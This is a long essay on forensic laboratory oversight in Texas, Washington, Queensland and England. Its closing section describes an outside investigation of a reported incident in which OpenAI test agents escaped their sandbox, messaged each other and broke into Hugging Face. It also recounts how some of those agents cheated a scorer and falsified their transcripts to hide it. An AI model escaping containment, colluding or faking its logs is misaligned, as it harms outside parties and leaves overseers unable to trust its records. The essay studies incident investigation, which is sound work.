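The Texas legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005, after the failures in Houston and elsewhere. Crime laboratories must report professional negligence or misconduct to it, and anyone can file a complaint, including a prisoner or a laboratory employee. Examiners have needed a licence from the commission since 2019, and it also oversees accreditation. Texas courts can't admit evidence in certain disciplines from an unaccredited laboratory, so the Houston centre arranged an extra audit in May 2026 before it began using a machine that produces DNA profiles within two hours.

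The Texas Forensic Science Commission reviews disclosures and complaints in public every three months. Its *FSC Meeting Agenda* (2026), for a July meeting, lists matters at state police laboratories in Austin, Lubbock and Weslaco, and a new complaint about the Houston centre's blood alcohol tests. The listing means only that somebody complained. Dookhan's colleagues in Massachusetts had no comparable way to raise concerns outside their laboratory.

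The commission depends on laboratories to recognise and report their own mistakes, so it can miss an error that nobody at the laboratory has noticed. It can't overturn a conviction, and by law its written reports are inadmissible in court. A laboratory can therefore admit a mistake without the other side being able to use the report as evidence, but a prisoner who wants to rely on the commission's findings has to prove them again.

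## Laboratories outside police control that failed: Washington, D.C. and Queensland

In 2009 the National Academies recommended taking public crime laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors, as Houston later did. A police chief who runs a laboratory controls its budget, decides which cases come first and can promote or dismiss its examiners, so examiners have a reason to please detectives even if nobody asks for a particular result. Washington, D.C. followed the advice, and the Australian state of Queensland already had its DNA laboratory under the health department. Both laboratories failed badly, and outsiders could see very little of their work.

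### Washington's new agency

Washington's crime laboratory belonged to the police until October 2012, when the city opened a separate Department of Forensic Sciences that reported to the mayor. According to the Office of the District of Columbia Auditor's *D.C. Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (2022), the department was the first independent forensic agency created after the National Academies' report. The law creating the department also set up a Science Advisory Board of nine outside members, who were to review every allegation of negligence, misconduct or error. A Stakeholder Council was meant to let police, prosecutors and public defenders raise problems with the service.

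The board was weak from the start. The original bill would have let it comment on the laboratory's budget, but the city council removed that power after the deputy mayor objected. The US Attorney's Office, the federal prosecutors who handle most serious crime in the capital, opposed having any board and called it redundant and costly. The members were volunteers with no staff. Houston's board has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff and can see the laboratory's records without going through the laboratory's managers.

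In 2018 the city's council allowed new rules written by the laboratory's own lawyer. The law required the laboratory to report every allegation to the board immediately, but under the rules managers investigated first and told the board only about complaints that led to a formal corrective action. The lawyer said this would spare the board trivial matters, but it also let managers decide which complaints against them were trivial. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021), commissioned by the city, says the board asked several times for case files and did not get them.

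Many examiners had moved from the police laboratory, and the new laboratory's independence did not fix the skill problems they brought with them. In 2012, before the move, an outside company tested 11 fingerprint examiners, and only two passed. SNA International could not find any action that the new laboratory took in response. Budowle, Carroll and Weller (2022), in *SNA Report Review*, pointed out that examiners who lacked the skills when they transferred had probably lacked them before, and suggested that prosecutors consider rechecking the police laboratory's old fingerprint cases as well.

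In 2015 the laboratory's accreditor suspended its DNA testing because analysts were misinterpreting mixtures. The mayor brought in a new director, Jenifer Smith, a former FBI DNA expert. The laboratory's own review of the failure looked only at the DNA unit, so the weaknesses in other units went unnoticed.

### The McLeod cartridge cases

The error that brought down the laboratory occurred in a murder prosecution, *United States v. Rondell McLeod*. Examiners compared cartridge cases from two homicide scenes and reported that one gun had fired both. An outside examiner hired by the US Attorney's Office concluded that they came from two guns. Prosecutors said four independent experts had since reached the same conclusion, according to *Long before latest DC crime lab troubles, some employees raised concerns* (2021) by the Washington radio station WTOP.

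The comparison had begun as a database lead, for which the laboratory used a shortened procedure that required an examiner to file only a photograph, a conclusion and a note of the marks that supported it. The photograph in the McLeod file came from an unrelated case, and the laboratory's checks missed the error. SNA International found a more serious problem in the examiners' judgment, because the two cartridge cases had plainly different marks from the breech face, the part of a gun that the head of the case presses against during firing.

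SNA International found that five of the laboratory's examiners had called the cartridge cases a match, while two, including a firearms supervisor, had said they came from different guns. The two were correct, but the managers then settled on "inconclusive", partly as a middle ground. That answer is supposed to mean that the marks are too poor to support a decision, yet all seven examiners had reached a definite one.

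Budowle and colleagues had interviewed former employees for an earlier audit and concluded that the managers chose "inconclusive" without examining the evidence further. The laboratory's detailed account to its accreditor and its advisory board left out the two examiners who had disagreed. Their findings surfaced only after the US Attorney's Office issued a subpoena and a judge ordered the laboratory to hand over the records.

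Smith defended the laboratory, saying that it had reviewed the result thoroughly and made reforms. She suggested that its "inconclusive" findings showed examiners being more cautious than prosecutors wanted. That explanation is reasonable in general, since an unclear result rarely helps a prosecutor, but it does not fit the McLeod case, where the prosecutors' own expert had ruled out the match.

### Why prosecutors found the error

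In Washington, prosecutors exposed a false match that could have helped them, although reformers had feared that prosecutors would press laboratories for convenient answers. The prosecutors had the money to hire experts, the legal power to demand records and a strong reason to look. In April 2020 they told Smith in a letter that they would send evidence for upcoming trials to private firearms examiners, because defence lawyers were attacking their cases over the laboratory's work. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia (2021), which prosecutes juvenile cases and some misdemeanours, quoted the letter when it referred the matter to the city's Inspector General.

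Earlier in April 2020 the two prosecutors' offices had asked Budowle, Carroll and Weller to audit the firearms unit. The laboratory refused to cooperate, so the auditors could not watch examiners at work, interview current staff or read case files on site. They relied on documents and former employees instead. Criminal Legal News reports that the auditors planned to review 60 cases and noted discrepancies in a dozen. In March 2021 the auditors said they had no confidence in the unit's results and that it should stop casework immediately.

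The accreditor suspended the whole forensic laboratory's accreditation on 2 April and withdrew it a month later, citing "credible evidence" of deliberate concealment. WTOP's *Embattled DC crime lab has accreditation suspended* (2021) reports that in January an official from the accreditor had told the laboratory's advisers that she had no reservations about the quality of its work. The accreditor changed its position because of information from the prosecutors' auditors. SNA International noted that the laboratory's paperwork had seemed, on the surface, to comply with the standard. Accreditation was a poor defence against the misconduct in Colorado for the same reason.

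The city's auditor, Kathleen Patterson, blamed the prosecutors as well as the laboratory. Her office found that the prosecutors had bypassed the official complaints process and so undermined the laboratory's independence. The US Attorney's Office replied that without its auditors the problems "may never have been discovered", as DCist's *An audit of the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences* reports. Patterson acknowledged that her audit did not deal much with the misconduct itself, according to WTOP's *New report faults DC crime lab's internal oversight* (2022).

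The prosecutors' argument is stronger, because the official process ran through the managers they were complaining about. The Stakeholder Council was no alternative. It had to meet at least twice a year, but met once in 2018, twice in 2019, once in 2020 and not at all in 2021. The public defenders called the meetings "a dog and pony show", and the federal prosecutors said they could not discuss their concerns there because the public defenders were in the room.

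Patterson's worry is still fair for other cases, because prosecutors who can commission their own audits and lobby an accreditor could use the same methods against a laboratory that is rightly cautious. Washington City Paper's *Bullet examination at crime lab* is sceptical of the prosecutors and opens with a 2019 court ruling on firearms evidence that went against one of them. Resentment over that ruling could explain why prosecutors started looking, but not the marks on the McLeod cartridge cases. SNA International, working for the city, agreed with the prosecutors' experts about those marks. It had won a contract to upgrade the laboratory's computer system, so any financial interest would have favoured the laboratory.

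Prosecutors are unlikely to be so vigilant every time. The FBI's overstated hair testimony helped them win cases for decades, and they had little reason to question it.

### Staff who objected

In 2019, near the end of Smith's first term, at least two former employees of the Washington laboratory took their concerns to the deputy mayor responsible for it. One told him that nobody reported quality problems because firings were so frequent. The mayor reappointed Smith for another four years. WTOP spoke to eight current and former employees, who wanted to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

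These accounts call for some caution, since unhappy former staff may have other grievances, and none of them said they had seen managers hide documents or press examiners to change a conclusion. But employees and board members interviewed by SNA International also described a workplace that discouraged open debate. Smith's administration, however, told the city that it listened to feedback from departing staff and kept an open door.

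Employees who disagreed with management had few safe ways to say so. The laboratory's complaints address was a general mailbox that received 10,473 emails in four years, 36 of them about actual complaints. A deputy recommended treating an allegation of missing drugs as a complaint, but Smith overruled the deputy and the laboratory logged it as an inquiry. The laboratory's general counsel reportedly told the firearms staff in March 2021 that the Inspector General's criminal investigation was "unlawful", and that they should tell him if investigators approached them. The head of the employees' union called this an attempt to coerce them. The city said it had encouraged staff to cooperate.

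Reporting problems outside the laboratory worked a little better. One firearms employee reported a gap in the chain of custody directly to the accreditor, which notified the laboratory. The laboratory opened a corrective action, but SNA International found similar gaps in the following years, so the report led to a corrected record but did not change the unit's habits. An outside body has to follow up on such reports, and it needs the authority to examine the files. Protection for staff who speak to outsiders is also at issue in AI companies, as in the dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

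### The slow return of services

After May 2021, Washington sent its evidence to private laboratories and the federal firearms bureau. In 2023, the US Attorney, Matthew Graves, said the loss of the laboratory was preventing his office from charging some suspects.

SNA International had suggested in December 2021 that the DNA and chemistry units could complete their corrections within weeks and apply for accreditation separately. Budowle and colleagues strongly disagreed because they thought no unit should resume casework until the laboratory had new leadership and a quality manager with the authority to stop work. The DNA and chemistry units took two years to return, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023), and there was still no date for the firearms unit. FOX 5 DC's later, undated *DC's crime lab regains accreditations* reported that the fingerprint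 unit had followed. The station called the laboratory "fully accredited", but the three units it listed did not include firearms.

The city also changed the laboratory's oversight. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Restoring Trust and Credibility to Forensic Sciences Amendment Act of 2022* (2022) turned the board into the Science Advisory and Review Board, gave it access to all the laboratory's records and a set procedure for handling complaints, and made its reports public. These changes address the reasons the old board failed, provided the new one also has staff to read the records.

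### Queensland's untested samples

A DNA laboratory measures how much DNA is in a sample before trying to produce a profile. Until early 2018, Queensland's laboratory automatically concentrated samples from major crimes if they contained between 0.001 and 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microlitre. It then stopped doing this, following one of the options in an internal review, according to a public inquiry quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) in *Forensics*.

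Skipping the concentration step can leave too little DNA for a profiling test to work. Suppose a swab yields 90 microlitres of liquid with 0.006 nanograms of DNA per microlitre. The sample holds 0.54 nanograms in total, about as much as 80 human cells contain. A test that uses 15 microlitres receives the DNA of only about 14 cells and may fail. If the filter loses no DNA, filtering the liquid down to 30 microlitres triples the concentration, and the same test receives the DNA of about 41 cells.

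After the change, the laboratory's scientists reported such samples as if they contained too little DNA to be useful. Some swore statements saying so for the courts, although nobody had tried the step that might have produced a profile. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Walter Sofronoff, found that some of these statements made between February 2018 and June 2022 were untrue or misleading. LabOnline's *Qld forensic scientists provided misleading information* reports that he recommended withdrawing and correcting them. Sofronoff's *Final Report* (2022) followed in December. Research Career's *DNA lab report released* says that its findings included "grave maladministration involving dishonesty", that managers had put speed first, and that thousands of serious cases would need review.

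The police could not easily have caught this, because they had accepted the change based on the laboratory's own analysis, and a detective who reads that a sample contains too little DNA has no reason to ask for more tests. Defendants also had little reason to challenge such a result, as with Missy Woods's reports in Colorado, though another person's DNA profile might have cleared some of them. In Queensland, however, the omission was laboratory policy and affected every sample in the range.

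Scientists at the laboratory could see the problem, and several told the inquiry that managers had dismissed their concerns. Outside pressure forced action. In a 2021 podcast from the newspaper *The Australian* about the murder of Shandee Blackburn, the forensic biologist Kirsty Wright questioned the laboratory's work. Its managers could not overrule her because she did not work there.

In November 2023 a second inquiry, led by another retired judge, Annabelle Bennett, reported on an automated DNA extraction method that the laboratory had introduced in October 2007. LabOnline's *Report released into Qld's "flawed" DNA extraction method* reports that the inquiry called the project "fatally flawed" and found that the laboratory had sacrificed sound science under pressure to work faster. The method was introduced more than ten years before the threshold change, which suggests that replacing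 the managers responsible for one bad decision would not have been enough.

The state accepted every recommendation from both inquiries and committed A$170 million, according to Forensic Science Queensland's *Commissions of inquiry*. Queensland Health's *The Commission of Inquiry into Forensic DNA Testing in Queensland* mentions an interim arrangement with a board. The Forensic Science Queensland Act 2024 then made the laboratory's director an independent statutory officer and created an advisory council. Independence protects the director from outside pressure, but Sofronoff found dishonesty inside the laboratory. The new arrangement's value therefore depends heavily on what information the council can see and whether staff can contact it without going through the director.

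### Should laboratories be close to the police?

Supporters of separation do not think these failures refute it. After losing its accreditation, the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences still defended the city's policy of keeping the laboratory independent of police and prosecutors. The city administrator argued that a laboratory is best protected from outside influence when it reports to the mayor and is overseen by the city council and a scientific board. The weak fingerprint examiners came from the police laboratory, and Houston's old police laboratory had been at least as bad as Washington's new one.

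Critics reply that a separate laboratory can become unresponsive to the agencies it serves. SNA International called Washington's laboratory "independent to a fault" and thought its leaders had taken independence to mean ignoring the needs of police and prosecutors. The laboratory's recent customer surveys had left out its largest client, the US Attorney's Office. SNA International also interpreted the National Academies as allowing a laboratory to stay inside a police agency if it controls its own budget and priorities, as the drug unit of the Massachusetts State Police did.

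Police departments make a more practical case for running their own laboratories, based mostly on speed. In November 2026 the police in Warren, Michigan, opened a renovated laboratory that is meant to produce leads within hours, according to Police1's *Vital leads in hours instead of weeks* (2026). Atlanta's police have an accredited laboratory, so they don't have to rely on the state's for some kinds of evidence, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta police give rare look inside forensic lab that helps crack crimes* (2026). Cleveland depends on the county for DNA, ballistics and drug testing, and *Crime Lab Funding Dispute Could Delay Cleveland Police Investigations* (2026) warns of a backlog if the two governments can't agree on a new contract.

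Fast leads are valuable, and an early result can clear a suspect before an arrest. But the Warren and Atlanta examples are not evidence about accuracy, and Queensland's managers sacrificed quality for speed even though no police chief oversaw them. A police department could run quick, provisional tests in its own laboratory and send the evidence for trial to a separate one. Detectives would still get their leads quickly, and the examiner who testifies would not work for the police.

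The word "customer", which SNA International uses, also obscures part of the problem. A laboratory should ask police and prosecutors which items they need tested and how soon, but it should not let them influence the result. The people with the most to lose from a wrong result are often defendants and victims, who never order a test. The people who oversee a body that investigates AI incidents will be in the position of Washington's board if they see only the body's summaries. They will need to be able to open the clinic's transcript themselves.

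The Washington and Queensland cases can't show whether independent laboratories make more mistakes than police laboratories, because both laboratories became known through their failures. To find out, researchers would have to send the same blind samples to many laboratories of each kind and compare the error rates.

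## England and Wales after the closure of the national forensic laboratory

The British government closed its national laboratory, the Forensic Science Service, in 2012, whereas Washington and Queensland set out to repair theirs. The closure left forensic work in England and Wales to private companies and the police. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own public laboratories. Fourteen years after the closure, ministers want a national service again, and scientists and members of the House of Lords are arguing with them about who should run it.

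### How the Forensic Science Service closed

The service belonged to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and set up the world's first national DNA database in 1995. Ruth Morgan, a professor of forensic science at University College London, recalled in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that the service had a research laboratory of 70 scientists who worked alongside the casework staff.

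From 1991 the service charged police forces for its work, and private laboratories began to compete with it. In 2005 the government turned it into a state-owned company. The company had to pay for several laboratories and a research arm, while its customers could send work to a cheaper rival or do it themselves. In December 2010 the government said the company was losing about £2 million a month and would close, which it did 15 months later.

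Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the 2000s, when the market was growing, were the best time for forensic science. Competition cut prices and cleared backlogs, and private laboratories helped solve old murders. Gallop set up and ran private laboratories, so she isn't a neutral judge. That market also included a large public laboratory, so its success is weak evidence of how a market works without one.

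As early as 2011, a UK parliamentary committee reported a widespread view that the forensics market was fragile, and it worried that the police were turning from customers into competitors.

### One buyer, then almost one seller

Local police forces are almost the only customers for forensic tests in any region. Their contracts were large and came up rarely, so companies bid very low to win them. Prices fell by 30–40% over six or seven years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report)*, a record of a 2021 debate.

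Companies then started to fail. Key Forensic Services went into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2018 and survived under a new owner. Cellmark, a much larger company, got into financial difficulty in 2024 because its costs had outgrown the prices in its old contracts. Eurofins, a multinational testing company, bought it that August after the competition authority investigated the deal. The police estimated that a sudden closure of Cellmark would have cost taxpayers about £30 million. Mark Pearse, a Eurofins director, gave this account to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2025. He put the market for traditional forensic work at £100 million to £110 million a year, and the combined turnover of Eurofins and Cellmark at just over £90 million. Key's turnover is about £18 million. Estimates of Eurofins's share of the outside market range from 80% to 86%.

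The market also had a serious quality failure. Toxicology laboratories test samples of known strength alongside the real ones to check that the instrument is accurate. In 2017 police began investigating staff at Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester, on suspicion of manipulating the data from these checks. Without reliable checks, nobody could tell which of the real results were right. The investigation covered about 10,500 cases, roughly three-quarters of them traffic offences such as drug-driving. Private ownership can't be the whole explanation, because Missy Woods manipulated data in a public laboratory. But the retesting fell on a few other laboratories that also had their normal work to do.

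Police forces meanwhile built up their own units, partly by hiring scientists from the private laboratories. Des Vanhinsbergh, Key's managing director, said that police laboratories pay considerably more and offer a better pension. He argued that police laboratories can't be cheaper than a large private one because each handles far fewer samples. However, he competes with them, and he conceded that nobody seems to have published what they cost. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, estimated in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) that police forces spend about £550 million a year on forensic work, of which about £90 million goes to private companies.

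### Lost specialists and waiting phones

The disciplines most at risk are those that examine fibres, glass, paint, shoeprints and gunshot residue. Police once used them on many burglaries but now rely on DNA, fingerprints and security cameras. These disciplines bring in about 4% of the revenue of Eurofins's British laboratories and lose money. When the company raised its prices, demand fell further.

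A court may still need this evidence in a murder case. Scientists re-examining the killing of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a gang stabbed in London in 1993, found the vital blood only while looking for textile fibres, after a direct search for blood had missed it. Gallop said that fewer than five scientists can now lead such complex historical investigations.

The way police buy forensic work has made the losses worse. A recent £40 million tender put all these disciplines into a single lot, and Key could not bid for it because it could not provide all of them. Vanhinsbergh expects to lose experts in gunshot residue, glass and footwear. Pearse wants the government to pay an annual retainer to preserve the skills, and says it would cost little more than the £3 million to £4 million a year that the work already brings in. His company would be the main recipient, but Key's warning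 about the same disciplines supports his case.

Defence experts are also leaving. Pearse said that legal aid, the public fund that pays for most criminal defence, typically pays an expert £83 an hour, while prosecutors pay about £130. Defence experts often wait until after the trial for their money, and Key gave up this work because it did not pay. Their loss matters for accuracy because they check the prosecution's results. Gallop described near misses in which a defence scientist caught a mistake just before it reached court.

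The police do most of the work on phones and computers themselves, with help from small companies. More than 20,000 devices were waiting for examination at the beginning of 2026, only slightly fewer than in 2019. Jones warned that this total can mislead, because officers may seize ten devices in a raid and examine the important one within a day, and the other nine then count as backlog. She is right that the total is a poor measure of the problem, but she can't show that the delays are harmless without figures on how long urgent devices wait.

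### A regulator with few alternatives

The government appointed the first Forensic Science Regulator in 2008. For more than a decade, the Regulator could publish standards and give advice but could not force anyone to comply. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the office responsibility for a code of practice and the power to enforce it, as the Regulator explained in evidence to Parliament. The code took effect in October 2023. It sets quality requirements for listed activities, including accreditation for many of them, and examiners must tell the court if they do not comply. The Regulator can investigate a laboratory and issue a compliance notice, which can stop it from doing a type of work until it corrects the problem.

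The Regulator can't easily ban a provider when no other company can do its work, so the threat of a ban is much weaker than the Regulator's formal powers suggest. Eurofins and Cellmark have about 1,000 staff in Britain and Key has about 235. If the Regulator barred Eurofins from DNA testing, Key couldn't take over, and suspects and victims would have to wait.

The best evidence that this affects decisions concerns the police. According to the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science's *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025), the Regulator could not enforce the timetable for accreditation for fear of widespread disruption. Gallop said police forces had warned the Regulator that they could not do their job if he stopped their unaccredited tests, and the Regulator postponed the deadlines.

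The danger is still hypothetical for Eurofins. The Lords committee said the Regulator "may be unwilling" to punish a company with a near-monopoly, according to a summary in Forensic Magazine's *UK Committee*. Pearse denied that private companies are treated leniently and said they report their own mistakes to the Regulator. Christophe Prince, a Home Office official, cited the Regulator's recent intervention over methods of estimating vehicle speeds as a sign that its powers work. James Miller, a barrister, notes in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) that the Regulator has 14 staff and a budget that covers little beyond their pay.

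The code also has drawbacks. Gallop said scene-of-crime officers who used to visit six or seven scenes a day had told her they now manage one or two. A second version in 2025 relaxed the requirements for crime scenes, a change the government expected to save many hours of police time, according to Westminster Brief's *Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025* (2025).

### Two reports and a police plan

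A parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice set up the Westminster Commission, which Gallop and the forensic anthropologist Sue Black chaired. Its June 2025 report said the sector was in a "graveyard spiral", a pilots' term for a tightening descent that their efforts fail to correct. The report counted seven inquiries into forensic science in 20 years and at least six Home Office interventions in market or quality failures since 2017. The commission wanted police forces to stop expanding their own laboratories while reforms went ahead. It still considered a healthy competitive market the best way to provide forensic science.

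In February, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026) called for a national institute within the year to protect rare skills, train scientists and coordinate research. The committee also wanted police forces to publish data on their laboratories' capacity and quality incidents. It called for an independent national store for old evidence, which 43 police forces and several companies now keep to differing standards. In the long term, it wanted a "sterile corridor" separating forensic scientists from police, as in Scotland, where the scientists work for a separate public authority.

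By then the government had published its own plan in a white paper on police reform. A new National Police Service would run a national forensic service, buy equipment for the whole country and plan the workforce, which the white paper put at about 4,000 police practitioners. Jones accepted much of the critics' diagnosis. She said pushing responsibility away from the Home Office, partly by closing the Forensic Science Service, "has not worked as a model".

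The main dispute is about independence. Jones believes that common training, the Regulator's code and a national team that staff can take concerns to will protect scientists who work for the police, and she cites Finland, where forensic science comes under the police. She described the Scottish arrangement as perfectly decent and did not rule out adopting it one day. Carole McCartney, a law professor and member of the Westminster Commission, had already told the Lords committee in November 2025 that the danger is that a police organisation's culture can influence scientists unconsciously, even if nobody asks them to change a result. In the Mayfield case, knowing a colleague's conclusion was enough to influence experienced examiners.

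The critics do not all agree. Morgan urged caution about taking the work away from the police, who may want forensic science to succeed more than anyone else. Gallop called the white paper's plan "a major misstep" in a letter reported in The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026). She wants the Home Office to set prices and divide the work among accredited companies. This would remove the pressure to underbid but would still require enough companies to share the work.

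The two sides also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Jones said the system had become more stable because the Home Office no longer had to rescue companies near collapse. Much of that stability comes from Eurofins's purchase of Cellmark, which created the near-monopoly she herself called "very challenging". According to Miller, the government's response of 21 April 2026 accepted the need for a national service but showed little enthusiasm for the sterile corridor and relied on the Regulator to protect independence. The reforms will not take full effect until 2034, and Miller found that the response largely ignored the proposal for an institute in the meantime. In September the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the case for police reform, including a national police service, was unchanged under the new prime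 minister, Andy Burnham.

A single national service would probably purchase more effectively and know more about its own work than 43 separate police forces do. Those gains do not depend on police control, and the government has not explained why a service outside the police could not achieve them.

### Buying expertise

When the government closed the Forensic Science Service, it assumed that police forces could buy what they needed, which requires knowing what to ask for. Gallop said that the police staff who decide what to send to a laboratory are mostly not scientists, and that they tend to ask which test would prove the detective's theory. A scientist would first compare the prosecution's account with the defence's and look for evidence that could distinguish between them. Pearse said this has improved since the years just after the closure, when police would just order a list of tests.

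The £40 million tender had the same weakness. Pearse said none of its roughly 18 questions let a company describe its specific skills. The choice of an ecologist for a complicated crime scene therefore came down mainly to price. Pearse's company had an interest in being judged on more than price, but Vanhinsbergh, who did well in the tender, also blamed its structure for the loss of specialists.

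The ministries had lost their expertise too. Jones said the Home Office had for a long time had roughly "one man and his dog" working on forensics. When McCartney's commission asked the Ministry of Justice for a meeting, officials said the one person who had worked on the subject had left a year earlier and nobody had replaced him. The Home Office appointed a director of forensic services in 2025, and her first task was to find out what the country still had.

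An AI incident body that hires contractors could make the same mistake. If it ordered "a transcript review" after the clinic's agent deleted the bookings, it might get a competent review that never mentioned the database log. Governments that rely on private companies to evaluate AI systems need their own staff who can tell when the wrong question has been asked.

The Netherlands kept a national institute and also uses private laboratories. Eurofins does two-thirds of the DNA profiling for the Dutch police and justice system, alongside public scientists who can judge its work. This arrangement is expensive. The institute's budget was €114 million in 2024 for a country of about 18 million people, and Pearse said it overspent by more than €20 million. Gallop found its managers worried about private competitors, much as the Forensic Science Service's managers had been in the 1990s.

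Keeping some public expertise is easier than recreating it. The government took 15 months to close the Forensic Science Service, and a replacement is due 22 years after the closure. A new service can buy buildings and instruments quickly, but it will need experienced scientists to train its recruits, and many who trained at the old laboratory will have retired by then.

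## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

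OpenAI investigated the incident and also let three outsiders investigate it, two from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The company and the outsiders published separate reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the conditions the investigators worked under, so readers can compare what the investigators needed with what they got.

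### What METR asked for

In late July METR had published its view of how such investigations should work, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. It had documented 44 such incidents in a May report.

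METR thinks investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. It thinks they should also find out whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finally, they should look for the cause of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove that cause.

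Answering these questions would require a lot of access. Investigators would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce what it did, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like them to be able to test whether the behaviour changes when parts of the training data are left out. It accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

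### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The last question came from OpenAI. It was reasonable, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. But it also directed attention to a flaw in a test that wasn't OpenAI's.

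The agreement left out three of METR's own questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. It began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and ended on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Nearly all the data the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

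The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted.

| What METR's list calls for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the rest |
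| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Leaving out parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

The most serious gap was the lack of access to the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible for a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out experiments that could have tested an explanation. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator with enough authority could still run it under tight controls.

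The choice of transcripts also caused trouble. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. That kind of search tends to miss agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for their last visit, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The extra visits changed the investigators' understanding a good deal. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

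They also tested how complete the larger collection was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the check can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, and some agents did exchange files through outside services.

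### Transcripts the agents had falsified

A transcript is normally the best evidence of what an agent did, but some of these agents had altered theirs. They had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to hide the cheating. The scorer did not check transcripts for cheating.

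The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries falsified in this way. In one, the agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows the computer printing "SPOOFTEST" immediately.

All the falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small tests like this one, and were obvious once somebody looked. METR argues that an agent would have had to get much better at falsifying transcripts before it could do so without leaving a trace, and that the investigators would then have expected to see some mediocre attempts. They found none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search done mostly by an AI classifier, which is known to have missed some cases, including falsified entries by the agent that founded the message board. The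 true share is probably higher than 7%.

The agents paid much less attention to their chain of thought. Many wrote openly about how they meant to trick the scorer, and METR isn't sure why they expected nobody to read it. In most incidents, an investigator would use the logs to check whether the reasoning is honest, but here the reasoning helped to reveal that the logs were misleading. METR found that these agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. An agent that did would have good reason to keep its plans out of its chain of thought, so investigators can't count on finding such evidence next time.

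The dates OpenAI had set made it harder to check the other main source, a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator access that probably made it possible to delete or edit messages. The investigators think tampering is unlikely, because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages and saw little reason for them to do it. But they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, so they could not check whether agents had tampered with the board in that period.

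OpenAI wrote in its own report that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but the investigators found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read some other record, but OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims.

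Records that the agents could not reach are the best protection against this problem. Hugging Face kept its own logs and published its own analysis on 29 July, counting about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face also said it cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

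### AI agents as examiners

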